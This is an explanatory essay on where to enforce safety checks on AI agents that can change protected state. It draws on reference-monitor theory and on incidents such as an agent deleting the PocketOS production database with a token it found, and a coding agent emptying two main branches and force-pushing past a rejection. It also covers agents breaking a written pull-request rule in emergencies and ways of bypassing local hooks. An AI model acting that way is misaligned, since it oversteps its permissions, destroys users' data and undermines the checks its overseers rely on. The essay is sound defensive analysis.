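# Where to enforce safety checks when AI agents can change protected state

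## What protected state is and what makes a check impossible to bypass

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, a command line or network interfaces. Software teams now let agents change code, databases and cloud settings, and guard them with checks such as automated tests, policy rules and approval by a second person. A check helps only if the agent's change has to pass it, which depends on where the team puts the check. Computer security researchers took up this problem in the early 1970s, and much of the vocabulary dates from then.

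Suppose a team keeps the code of a payment service on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and requires every change to be read by a colleague and pass the tests before it reaches the main branch. The tests start and the colleague is notified when somebody opens a merge request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a branch (GitHub calls it a pull request). A developer asks an agent to repair a broken nightly build and gives it a token that lets it write to the repository. The agent finds a wrong version number, corrects it, pushes the correction straight to the main branch and reports that the build works again. Because nobody opened a merge request, no tests ran and no colleague read the change. The agent used a permission the team had given it to change the main branch by a route that had no checks.

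### What the agent did, step by step

Whoever sets up an agent can let it act through tools, APIs or a shell. A tool is a named function with fixed parameters, such as "open a merge request", which the surrounding program runs when the model outputs a call to it. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. A shell is a command line on which the agent can run any program installed on the machine. The shell is by far the broadest of these, because an agent that has one can write a short script to call any API it can reach. Giving an agent a tool for opening merge requests therefore restricts it very little if it also has a shell and a token.

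The code is stored in Git, the version control program that keeps its history. A commit is a stored snapshot of the project. Git names every stored object by a hash, a code computed from the object's contents, so nobody can alter a commit without producing a different one. A ref can be changed. It is a named pointer, such as a tag or the main branch, that marks which commit is current. Git's glossary defines pushing as copying the missing objects into the remote repository and then updating the remote ref. The push fails if the commit at the remote ref is not an ancestor of the new one. This condition prevents history from being lost but doesn't test whether the new code is any good.

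Merge requests are a feature that the hosting service adds. Teams usually pair them with continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically builds and tests the code after events such as a push or a new merge request, and posts the result.

A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that a service accepts as proof of who is asking. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading or writing. It also distinguishes authenticating, which means verifying the identity behind a request, from authorizing, which means granting that identity access. Tokens tend to blur these two steps, and the token in the case did both at once. Its write permission covered the whole repository, and the server had no record that the team meant to exclude the main branch.

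### Protected state, write paths and the two halves of a check

Protected state is data or configuration that may change only under stated conditions. Here it is the position of a single ref, main. The agent could have pushed a hundred commits to its own branches without changing it. In other systems, it might be the rows of a production database or an access policy.

Access policies belong on that list because anyone who can change a policy can grant themselves the access it denies. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this by asking whether there is any way a user called O'Hara could access file X. To answer, one must check whether O'Hara already has access, whether O'Hara may change the file's access settings, whether O'Hara may change who may change them, and so on. Similarly, an agent that cannot push to main but can edit the rule that stops it can change the rule and then push.

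A write path is the combination of credential, interface and operation through which an actor can change protected state. Merging an approved merge request on the website is one path to main. The agent's push with its token was another, and the team had put its check only on the website path. GitHub also offers an API call, "Update a reference", that points a ref at a different commit. The call requires write permission on the repository's contents, and unless a rule forbids it, an actor whose token has that permission can move main without a push or a merge request.

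A check has two parts, which can run in different places. The decision point evaluates the policy, and the enforcement point blocks the proposed change or lets it through. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) further divides the decision point into a policy engine, which grants or denies, and a policy administrator, which sends the verdict to the enforcement point as commands. In the invented case, the CI service and the colleague were the decision point, and may well have been a good one, but the team had no enforcement point to keep main from changing until their verdict arrived. The tests could safely run on a remote machine as long as a component at the repository waits for them before letting the change through. For company networks, NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* similarly focuses protection on resources instead of network segments.

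Without an enforcement point, a check is advisory, meaning it works only if the actor chooses to follow or run it. The house rule was advisory, and so is a sentence in the agent's instructions that forbids direct pushes. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that untrusted text can override the sentence meant to control it because both reach the model in the same input. Git can also run a script, called a hook, that can abort a command before it completes. A hook on the developer's own machine is advisory too, because the agent can usually edit the directory that contains it.

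Advisory checks are useful for preventing accidents. Saltzer and Schroeder grant that devices that only reduce accidents are often essential, because careful design can make an accidental bypass as rare as one likes. But they object to relying on such devices against deliberate bypass, writing that "mistake-preventing mechanisms that can be deliberately bypassed have little value in providing protection". Agents don't fit neatly into either case. An agent that meets an error and tries another command has no hostile purpose, but it may search for a working route about as persistently as an attacker would, so it seems safer to plan for deliberate bypass.

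### Anderson's reference monitor

A check that nobody can bypass has a fairly exact definition. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences had tried to keep outsiders away from the machine. The new worry was a malicious user with a legitimate account, who was already inside any such barrier and could write and run his own programs. An agent with a shell is in much the same position, whether or not it is malicious, because it has a valid login and can run whatever it writes.

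The reference monitor is the idea that the system validates every reference by any program to any program, data or device against a list of authorized types of reference. Anderson pictures the list as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (such as a file or device). Each cell lists the subject's privileges over the object. The hardware and software that implement the idea are called the reference validation mechanism, which must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for complete analysis and testing.

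His reasons apply directly here. If someone can alter the mechanism, its verdicts can't be trusted. If the system suspends the mechanism for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. And there is no basis for certifying the system unless someone can show that the mechanism works correctly in all cases.

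Anderson applied the requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write files, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the mechanism was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because it ran to 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already penetrated it several times.

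The invented team does no better. Its check fails the requirement that it always be invoked, because it starts only when someone opens a merge request, which is optional. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a fix, a server-side rule that allows changes to the branch only through a merge request with the required number of approvals. Someone has to turn the rule on, and by default it does not apply to repository administrators. By Anderson's reasoning about suspended checks, those administrators and every program that runs with their credentials become part of the security apparatus. If the developer in the case was an administrator and lent the agent a personal token, the new rule would have made no difference. GitHub's alternative to such branch rules is the ruleset, a set of server-side rules on who may update which branches, tags or files and under what conditions. Its bypass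 list contains the people, teams or applications exempt from those rules.

The check is also not tamper-proof. The tests are files in the repository that the agent can write to, so a single commit can change the code and weaken the test that would have caught the change. On GitHub, anyone with write permission can also set the state of a status check, which reports whether a test passed, unless the team accepts that status from only one named application.

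As it stood, the house rule was spread across a CI script, some notification settings and several people's habits, so nobody could analyse it completely. A server-side rule comes much closer to meeting Anderson's size requirement, because its condition fits in a sentence and the team can test it from outside, one write path at a time. But GitHub's customers cannot inspect the code that applies the rule, so they take part of this requirement on trust.

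Anderson also lists what the concept assumes, including positive identification of every user at all times, physical security and protected communications. Identification is the difficult requirement for agents. When an agent pushes with a developer's token, the server checks the developer's rights and accepts the push, as it should if the developer were pushing.

### Five principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms three years after Anderson's report, and five of them bear directly on where to put a check. The two present all eight as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves careful review.

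Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" calls it the primary underpinning of a protection system. It applies during normal operation and also during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when people tend to use a special account. It requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. It also requires skepticism about any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority may have changed since.

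Under fail-safe defaults, access is refused unless it is explicitly permitted. This makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse legitimate access, which somebody complains about, while a faulty mechanism for listing exclusions tends to allow access it should refuse, which can go unnoticed in normal use. An enforcement point that fails closed applies the same idea to breakdowns by refusing the change when the check cannot run. An unprotected branch on GitHub has the opposite default, since anyone with write permission can move it until somebody adds a rule.

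Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. Someone has to inspect it line by line, and they can finish only if it is small. The inspection is necessary because errors that open an unwanted path stay hidden in ordinary use, when users do not try improper paths. The invented team could have worked for years without learning that main accepted direct pushes.

Least privilege is the practice of giving each actor only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. It limits the damage from an accident and reduces the number of programs that must be audited afterwards. But according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the task requires them. Least privilege is hard to apply to agents partly because a language model can perform so many functions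 that it is difficult to determine in advance what it will need. The agent in the case needed to write to a branch, but not to main.

Separation of privilege requires two keys to open a lock, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. Different people or programs can hold the keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. Code review is meant to work like this, with the author holding one key and the reviewer the other. GitHub has an option to require approval from someone other than the person who made the latest push. The protection is lost if the agent that pushes a change can also operate the account that approves it.

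*Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026), a design for agents that handle money, still treats four of these five ideas as foundational, all except economy of mechanism.

### Checking the proposal and checking the change

A merge request is an example of a staged write, a change recorded as a proposal and applied later by a different component from the one that proposed it. The tests and the colleague examine the proposal, but the team wants to control the change itself, which is the movement of main to a new commit. If changes can also reach main by other routes, a check on proposals covers only the people and programs that choose to propose. Checking proposals can be equivalent to checking changes only if the server requires every change to start as a proposal.

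Even then, the server has to apply the change the reviewer approved. A contributor may add commits after the approval. If the team turns on the relevant setting, GitHub records the difference between the branch and main at approval and dismisses the approval if that difference later changes. Main may also have changed while the tests were running, in which case the merge produces a combination that nobody has tested. GitHub's "strict" setting requires the branch to be up to date with main before the merge. GitHub warns that checks may fail after merging under the "loose" setting, which doesn't have this requirement.

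*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) puts the general condition in symbols. Let Req(*a*) be the set of protected effects that an action *a* requests, as verified at the boundary where the check sits, and let Eff(*S*, *a*) be the set of effects that *a* actually produces when it runs in state *S*. A check on the request is sound only if

Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*),

that is, if the action produces no protected effect that the request left out. A tool called "format the code" whose latest version also pushes to main breaks the condition, however carefully somebody examined the request to format.

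The alternative is to check every change when it is about to take effect, wherever it came from. *Kairos* (2026), a monitor for agents, does something similar by holding effects back and validating them just before they become permanent. This can work well for automated tests on a repository. It suits human review less well, because a colleague may take a day to answer and a push cannot reasonably wait that long. A team that wants a person to read every change will usually end up requiring that each one be submitted as a proposal first.

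### A check that always runs can still test the wrong thing

Suppose the team repairs all of this. The rule now applies to administrators, the agent has its own token, and main changes only through approved merge requests. The agent proposes its new version number, the tests pass, and the colleague approves after ten seconds. That version has a known security flaw that none of the tests check for, so the flaw enters the payment service even though every part of the enforcement worked.

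The gap can also be in what counts as passing. GitHub accepts a required status check whose result is successful, skipped or neutral, so a skipped test job satisfies the rule without testing anything.

Saltzer and Schroeder saw this danger in their own subject. They warned that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms, especially those that are logically impossible to defeat, may lead to "false confidence in the system as a whole". Preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it would require showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat. The team can show that the main branch refuses an unapproved push by trying one, but it can't run a similar experiment for flaws that its tests don't cover and its reviewers don't know to look for.

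## Listing every path that can change the protected state

The payment team could have discovered in an afternoon that main accepted direct pushes if someone had listed every way to change main. A team needs a list of write paths before it decides where to put a check, because otherwise it will guard only the paths that people remember.

### Building the inventory

The work has five steps:

1. Name the state to protect.
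2. List the operations that change it.
3. List the interfaces that offer each operation.
4. List the credentials that each interface accepts.
5. Find out which of those credentials the agent holds or could find.

The protected state needs a precise name because "the production database" can mean the rows of data, the backups, or the volume, which is the virtual disk where a cloud provider stores the data. Someone with a database login can delete the rows with a SQL command, while someone with an account at the cloud provider can delete the whole volume without sending the database any command. The rows, the volume and the backups therefore each need their own list of operations that can change them.

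The list should include operations that nobody on the team uses, even deprecated ones. Railway, a cloud platform that hosts applications and databases, keeps deprecated API operations working for a while after marking them for removal. Railway's *Public API* explains that a client can request the schema, which describes the available operations, but has to ask explicitly for the deprecated ones. The list should also cover operations other than volume deletion. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* gives calls that change where a volume is mounted, restore a backup and delete a backup.

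One operation often has several interfaces. A Railway user can delete a volume from the dashboard, with a command-line program or through the API. Railway's published source code for the command-line program includes a confirmation prompt and a two-factor check, but an agent that calls the API directly bypasses the program's checks. Third parties add interfaces too. Glama, a directory of tool servers for agents, lists a server whose delete function makes the same API call, and a volume's owner may not know that server exists.

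The team should record which credentials each interface actually accepts, which can be more than anyone intended. In October 2026 an attacker stole a credential from the servers on which Railway builds its customers' programs. Railway meant the credential to authorize only the work needed to complete builds, but an internal scheduling service accepted it as a trusted client, which let the attacker read part of the history of other builds, including some of their secret variables (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*). The same credential could fetch a copy of Railway's source code, which helped the attacker find further weaknesses. By the time Railway evicted the attacker, the chain of exploits had exposed variables from up to 1.85% of customer workspaces, about 100,000.

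Trying each credential on each interface would reveal unexpected access, but the status code alone may not show whether a request was allowed. Railway's public API, for example, returns status 200, the usual code for success, even when it denies a request for lack of authority, and puts the denial in the response body. A script that reads only the status code would record a rejected credential as accepted.

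The last step covers every credential the agent can reach, including those nobody gave it. An agent on a developer's machine usually runs under that developer's user account, so it can read the same configuration files, environment variables and saved logins. Any credential it finds may give access to others, as the build credential did, so the search should continue until it finds no new ones.

### Indirect paths

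An agent can also change protected state by having another program or person do it. Suppose it adds a line to a migration (a script that alters the structure of a database), and a developer later runs the script. The added line runs under the developer's login, so the agent can change the database without a login of its own.

A pipeline, the series of automatic steps that a commit sets off, has the same effect without waiting for a person. On Railway, a push to the branch that a service tracks triggers a new deployment unless somebody has turned this off (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle*, 2026). Administrators can restrict an environment, which hides its variables and logs from other members, but those members can still deploy to it with a push, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of an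 incident described below. If the production environment is restricted, an agent with those members' rights can't read the database password, but it can push code that uses the password once deployed.

Pipelines also change, so an inventory can go out of date. In April 2025 Grafana Labs, a software company, received an alert that someone had used one of its canary tokens, which are decoy credentials planted to reveal a thief. The company's *Grafana security update* (2025) traces the theft to a recently enabled GitHub Action, an automated job that had given an outsider access to a limited number of tokens. An inventory made before the company enabled that job would have missed this path.

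Backup jobs are easy to overlook because people think of them as reading data. Railway's guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends a scheduled job that copies the database to separate storage. The job has the database service's own connection string, which isn't limited to reading, and keys to the storage. The guide also suggests adding a command that removes old copies, so those keys allow deleting as well as writing. An agent that can edit the job's script could damage both the database and its backups.

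Permission to edit the rules is also a path, as the O'Hara example showed, and so is any credential the rules don't apply to. Railway's *Access groups* describes a feature that limits which projects each workspace member can reach. A workspace administrator can switch it off. Even when it is on, it doesn't restrict workspace tokens, because they authenticate as the workspace itself and belong to no group. Railway advises customers to treat such a token as equivalent to administrator access.

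### Testing the inventory as a graph

Once the list is complete, the team can draw it as a graph. The agent, the interfaces, the scripts, pipelines and backup jobs, and the protected state are all nodes. An arrow runs from one node to another wherever the first can act on the second. The team then erases every node where a check stops unapproved changes. If a route from the agent to the protected state remains, the checks are incomplete.

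Graph theorists call a set of nodes whose removal separates two others a vertex cut. Let *a* be the agent, *s* the state and *C* the set of checked nodes, which includes neither *a* nor *s*. The checks are complete exactly when

*P* ∩ *C* ≠ ∅ for every route *P* from *a* to *s*,

that is, when every route passes through at least one checked node.

Suppose the payment team wants to protect its customer table. An administration website can change the table and asks a second person to approve each edit. A deployment tool can change it too, and rejects destructive commands. Two years ago an analyst also set up a reporting program with a database login that happens to allow writing, and everybody has forgotten about it. The agent can reach all three:

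- agent → website → table
- agent → deployment tool → table
- agent → reporting program → table

If only the website and the deployment tool are blocked, the agent can still reach the table through the reporting program. The three routes have no intermediate point in common, so blocking access at the interfaces requires blocking all three, plus any interface that someone adds later.

However, the drawing leaves out the database server. The website, the deployment tool and the reporting program all send their commands to it, and only the server writes to the table. Once the team adds the server to the drawing, erasing that node breaks every route, including routes through interfaces that nobody has built yet. The resource's own server is therefore often the smallest cut, although size is only one consideration in choosing where to put a check.

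If the cloud provider's API can delete the volume under the database, a check on the database server doesn't cover every path, because that deletion bypasses the database server. Covering every path then requires checks on at least two servers, the database server and the provider's server.

*Automating Security Mediation Placement* (King, Muthukumaran and colleagues, 2010) applies the same idea inside programs. It builds a graph in which a vertex cut corresponds to the points where a programmer can insert checks that satisfy the security policy. The software suggested minimum cuts for Java programs of 20,000 lines. It derived the graph from the code, whereas a team drawing a graph of its own cloud accounts works from documentation and memory. The test cannot reveal a route that the team left out of the graph.

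After finding the right server, the team still has to examine its operations, because a server performs many of them. In *Leveraging “Choice” to Automate Authorization Hook Placement*, Muthukumaran, Jaeger and Ganapathy write that servers managing resources for clients who distrust one another need authorization hooks, which are calls to a check. The hooks must be placed to achieve complete mediation, meaning that every security-sensitive operation is checked. The team may therefore erase a server from the graph only if its check covers every operation that changes the state, for every credential. If the check covers only some operations, each operation should be a separate node. The team also has to repeat the test with the check's own settings, instead of the table, as the protected state.

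### How an agent deleted the PocketOS database

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and customers. On 24 April 2026, the date given in AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, an agent deleted the company's production database. The agent was running in Cursor, a programming tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident before anyone knew whether the data would be recovered, and he is the only source for some details.

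According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system used for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. It looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and deleted the volume in nine seconds. Abdelwahab confirms the central facts on Railway's behalf. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and sent the API one `volumeDelete` request for a production volume. The token was valid, so the API ran the deletion immediately.

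The agent also had written rules against destructive actions, but these were advisory and did not prevent the deletion. When asked afterwards, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and that it had broken the rules. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour.

Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that when critics suggested Crane had given the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it". Whether access was given or found hardly matters for an inventory, since any token in a file the agent can read counts as one it could find.

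The token had account scope, Railway's broadest, which covers everything its owner can access in every workspace. Crane says he created it only to add and remove custom web domains, and that Railway gave no warning of how broad it was. Abdelwahab concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway also had tokens limited to a single workspace or to a single environment in one project, so Crane goes too far in calling every Railway token "effectively root". A token for the staging environment alone could not have accessed production. But Railway's documentation distinguishes these tokens by how much of an account they cover, not by which operations they permit, so a narrower token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete the production volume.

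Railway had a safeguard against mistaken deletion, but it applied to the dashboard and not to the API. *Image Upgrades, Passkeys, Restore Deleted Volumes* (Railway, 2025) announced in August 2025 that customers could restore deleted volumes for 48 hours. The API documentation warned that deletion was permanent. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a user reported on Railway's forum that they had deleted the wrong production volume through the same API call (antjanlaban, *Postgress volume lost*, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately".

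The graph shows how this could happen even though Railway describes its dashboard and public API as the same API. Brody, answering for Railway in the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, explains that deletions from the dashboard took a path with a grace period, while PocketOS's request called an operation that had none. Both requests went to Railway's server, which would have been a good place for a cut, but the grace period applied to only one of the two operations there. A customer could probably have spotted this in advance by following a suggestion in Railway's documentation to perform an action in the dashboard and watch the browser's network tab to see which operation it calls.

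The backups seemed to have been deleted along with the volume. Crane concluded that they had been stored in the volume itself, citing a line in Railway's *Backups* that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite for every customer, including those who have not set up backups. Crane did not know whether any of this would help him. He restored a three-month-old copy, and more than 30 hours after the deletion he still had no answer from Railway about recovering the rest.

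Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's post of 27 April announcing the recovery, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again with all its data. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that the restoration took less than an hour once Railway's chief executive stepped in. Early press reports that PocketOS had permanently lost months of bookings were therefore wrong, although its customers spent a working Saturday without those records.

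Railway then changed the API so that deletions of volumes and their backups are delayed there too, with a 48-hour wait for volumes. The change seems to work. In meirelon's *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, from August 2026, a customer complained that the API kept reporting success while the volume remained, and learned that the volume was in its 48-hour window and that Railway had emailed a link for restoring it. Abdelwahab promised only to look again at how Railway presents the choice of tokens. In its later guidance on locking down a production project, Railway advised that production automation should almost never use the broadest kind of token.

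An inventory for a Postgres database on Railway shows how much of the problem these changes solved:

| Path to the data | What the actor needs | On 24 April 2026 | After Railway's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the volume in the dashboard | User's login | 48-hour delay | 48-hour delay |
| Call `volumeDelete` through the API | Account token | Immediate | 48-hour delay |
| Send a destructive SQL command | Database connection string | Immediate | Immediate |
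| Push code that sends such a command | Write access to the tracked branch | On deployment | On deployment |
| Put such a command in the backup script | Write access to the script | On the job's next run | On the job's next run |

In May 2026 another customer lost production data through SQL. docrocket-mad reported in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that one command had destroyed the tables holding a business's booking, customer and financial records. The customer had read Abdelwahab's post and asked Railway to recover the data from its disaster backups. Someone replied on the forum that the safeguards used for PocketOS covered volume deletion, and that this volume was intact. The database had run a valid command, which never passed through the part of Railway where the new delay applies.

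## Choosing where the check sits

An inventory usually shows several places where a check could block routes from an agent to the protected state. Checking at the resource's own server often covers every route with the fewest checks, but a check there runs after the agent has finished its work and has little information about the task. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that where a check is enforced determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block. The table compares seven positions, ordered from the agent to the state.

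| Position | Information available there | What a check there can stop | Who can disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions, a file that the agent's software adds to the model's input | The task, as far as the model has it | Nothing, if the model acts against them | The model, by not following them, and anyone who can edit the file |
| Command hook, a program that the agent's software runs before a tool call | The tool's name and arguments, including the text of a shell command | Calls whose text reveals the change | Anyone who can edit the settings |
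| Git hook on the same machine | The commits in the push and the local history | Pushes made with the `git` command, including those inside scripts | Any program under the same user account |
| Tool gateway, a separate service that forwards tool calls | Structured arguments and earlier calls | Calls that pass through it | The gateway's administrators |
| Operating system | Processes, files and network connections | Actions by any program on that machine | The machine's administrators |
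| The resource's server | The requested change, the current state and the credential | Every change that goes through that server | The server's administrators, and for themselves anyone on a bypass list |
| Detection after the change | The actual result, including side effects | Nothing, though it can prompt a repair | Whoever runs the monitoring |

### How a test script emptied two main branches

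In August 2026, a developer wrote on the blog of the software company Karakun that the coding agent Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Opus 5, had emptied the main branches of two personal projects. The developer had asked it for a script to tidy a build configuration file in YAML, a text format for settings, and the script had a bug that produced invalid YAML.

The agent wrote a unit test, which is supposed to run a small piece of code in isolation. But the test imported the script, and importing it ran the whole script. Running the test therefore cloned two repositories, committed the broken configuration to each and pushed it to both main branches.

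The agent noticed that the build was failing and tried to undo its commits. It worked from shallow clones, which contained only the latest commit. Git's revert command reverses the difference between a commit and the one before it. With no earlier commit available, Git treated the latest one as having created every file, so reverting it deleted every file. The agent had used an option that pauses before committing to allow inspection, but it committed and pushed without looking. This removed 151 files from one main branch and 723 from the other.

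One of the deletion commits also triggered a production deployment on Vercel, a hosting service. The build failed, so Vercel kept serving the previous version. The developer calls this pure luck, because an empty repository that built successfully could have replaced the live site. The agent eventually restored both repositories from full clones.

The developer had relied on the model's competence and on a classifier that decides whether each shell command is safe enough to run. Neither stopped the pushes, because each command looked ordinary on its own. As the only person pushing to the branches, the developer had left them without a server-side rule for convenience.

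A test pushed the broken configuration to main, so a command hook would have received only the command that started the test. The agent ran the push containing the deletions directly, so a command hook could have blocked it. A Git hook or a server rule could have blocked both pushes. The failed build alerted the agent to the original error, but the repair did far more damage.

Two weeks later, in another repository, Git rejected one of the agent's pushes because the remote branch did not match the last state recorded in the agent's copy. The agent immediately retried with an option that overrides the rejection. The push overwrote only the agent's own earlier commit, so nobody lost any work, but a rejection is only advisory if the agent can override it.

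### How far written instructions work

The developer then gave the agent written rules, one of which was to change the default branch only through a pull request. The agent had pushed a routine change straight to main when it had no rules, but it created a branch when it had this one. The developer repeated the task as an emergency in which production was down, a bad commit on main had broken the build and the team was waiting. In 2 of 7 runs, the agent pushed a correct fix to main despite the rule. It had read the rule and decided that the emergency justified an exception.

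Larger studies also find that agents follow instructions unevenly. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) turned written instructions from 268 repositories into scripts that test whether a commit complies, and ran them on commits made by agents. Mean compliance over 2,053 instructions was 59.8%, but few were close to that figure. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every commit checked and 37.3% in none.

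Those figures are rough. The median instruction had only three relevant commits, and only 67 of the 94 scripts that the researchers examined by hand tested their instruction correctly. The errors make compliance look too high in some cases and too low in others. Only 18 of the instructions concerned security.

Agents seem to break rules mostly for reasons other than not having read them. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of repository policies, found that giving agents the policies directly reduced mean violations only from 7.7 to 6.6 in runs that solved the task, with 22.6 policies triggered per run on average. Shortening the instruction file may not help much either. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) detected no effect of file length between 25 and 500 lines, but compliance tended to fall as the agent wrote more code in a session.

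*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a rules file with an enforced check in a preregistered experiment. Three coding agents did small tasks in which a forbidden step was tempting. For example, the approved address refused a request while the documentation described an old route marked "do not use". A filter in front of the service blocked and logged every forbidden request. Agents attempted one in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and in 2 of 45 with it. The exact 95% confidence intervals are about 1–18% and 1–15%, so the data cannot show whether the file helped. An error in Dhuri's run script left the filter on in both groups, so the experiment also does not show how many attempts would have succeeded without it.

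One secondary result suggests that the file did change behaviour. OpenCode, an agent running a DeepSeek model, made all five attempts. In all five relevant runs without the file, it also used an access token it had found in the repository. In five runs with the file, no such token reached the service, although the filter had to block one try.

The file also made Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, do worse on Dhuri's hidden tests. The agent applied one of the file's rules more widely than the tasks required, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, although its own tests passed every time. Written rules are easy to add and probably prevent some mistakes, but their effect still depends on how the model interprets them and whether it applies them.

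### Hooks on the agent's machine

A command hook runs without relying on the model's memory. As *YUL* (2026) explains, the agent's software calls the hook at a fixed point in its loop, and if the hook blocks a tool call, the model receives the hook's message instead of a result and can try a corrected call. Most widely used coding agents have such hooks, including Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, according to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026).

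Anthropic's guide to hooks in Claude Code describes several gaps in what they enforce. A hook on the file-editing tools misses changes the agent makes to files through the shell. If a hook fails with an error, the action usually goes ahead unless someone has configured the hook to block on failure. One setting disables all hooks, and a project's settings file can override the user's. Hooks an organization installs through centrally managed settings keep running unless someone disables them there.

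A Git hook also covers pushes inside scripts, because Git runs it on every push made with the `git` command, whichever program started it. Karakun's developer wrote one after the incident. Claude Code and Codex each set environment variables, which are named values that a program passes on to every program it starts. The hook refuses a push to main if it finds one of these variables, so the developer can still push by hand. If a push would rewrite a branch, the hook also checks that the local branch has at some point included the commit now on the server, and refuses the push if it has not.

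With the hook installed, the developer ran the emergency six more times, and each time the agent pushed its fix to a separate branch and waited for approval. The hook also accepts an approval variable, which is meant for the developer but which the agent could set itself. Twelve further runs tested whether it would. In some, nobody mentioned the variable. In others, the instructions reserved it for the developer. In a third group, the instructions reserved it and the developer also claimed to be on a flight and gave the agent full authority. The agent never set the variable or changed the main branch in any of the twelve runs.

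The post gives the counts without confidence intervals. The table adds exact 95% intervals for the rate of pushes to main:

| Emergency runs | Pushes to main | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule only | 2 of 7 | 4–71% |
| Local hook | 0 of 6 | 0–46% |
| Local hook, testing the approval variable | 0 of 12 | 0–26% |
| Both groups with the hook | 0 of 18 | 0–19% |

When *n* runs produce no pushes, the upper limit is the rate *p* at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 2.5%:

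(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.025, so *p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*).

The intervals overlap widely. If the hook made no difference, there would still be a 27% chance that both pushes in the first thirteen runs fell among the seven without it. But anyone can confirm that the hook refuses a marked push by reading its code or trying such a push. The 18 runs mainly measure how often the agent tries to get around the refusal, and they are compatible with a rate of almost one in five. They also come from a single author, who wrote the hook and chose the scenario.

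In another of the developer's trials, a small sample missed a failure that had already happened in real use. The developer replayed the original task five times with no rules, and each time the agent wrote a script that was safe to import. Five good runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 52%.

Because the agent can run commands on the machine, it can bypass the hook by removing the marker, granting itself the approval or telling Git to skip its hooks. A program that pushes without using the `git` command also bypasses it. The hook protects only machines where it is installed, so the same agent can push freely from a laptop without it.

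### Gateways and the operating system

A tool gateway runs the check as a separate service, out of the agent's reach. Dhuri's filter, a simple example, compared each request with a fixed list of forbidden ones, which was possible because Dhuri could write the list in advance. A gateway can also return a reason when it denies a call. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a monitor that tests tool calls against a formal policy, found that the model corrected denied calls more often with feedback than without it.

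But *LEANGUARD*'s guarantee depends on every consequential tool call passing through the monitor. The PocketOS agent called Railway's API directly, so it would have bypassed any gateway that depended on the agent to use it.

A check in the operating system covers more than a check on tool calls, because every program needs the operating system to open a file or a network connection. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The rules apply to every process the agent starts, so they cover a commit made by a script the agent wrote earlier, which a tool-call check would miss. Enforcement added 1.9% to the running time of agent workloads.

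A rule about branches can be hard to enforce in the kernel, which handles low-level operations. Zheng and colleagues concede that a rule against running the `git` program does not stop a custom Git client, although the client's network activity remains visible. Blocking that connection would also block the payment team's pushes to working branches, because they are encrypted and go to the same address as pushes to main. Ordinary system errors also give the agent little help. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests agents under operating-system restrictions and gives them only standard messages, such as the error for writing to a read-only disk. ActPlane adds a reason to its refusals so that the agent can correct itself.

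### The server and detection after the change

The resource's server has access to the current state and the exact change requested, regardless of who sent the request or from which machine, so it can refuse the change before it takes effect. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes how Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, can test a new resource against a policy and reject it before creating it. In Dhuri's runs without the filter, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 cases, and the service itself refused three of them.

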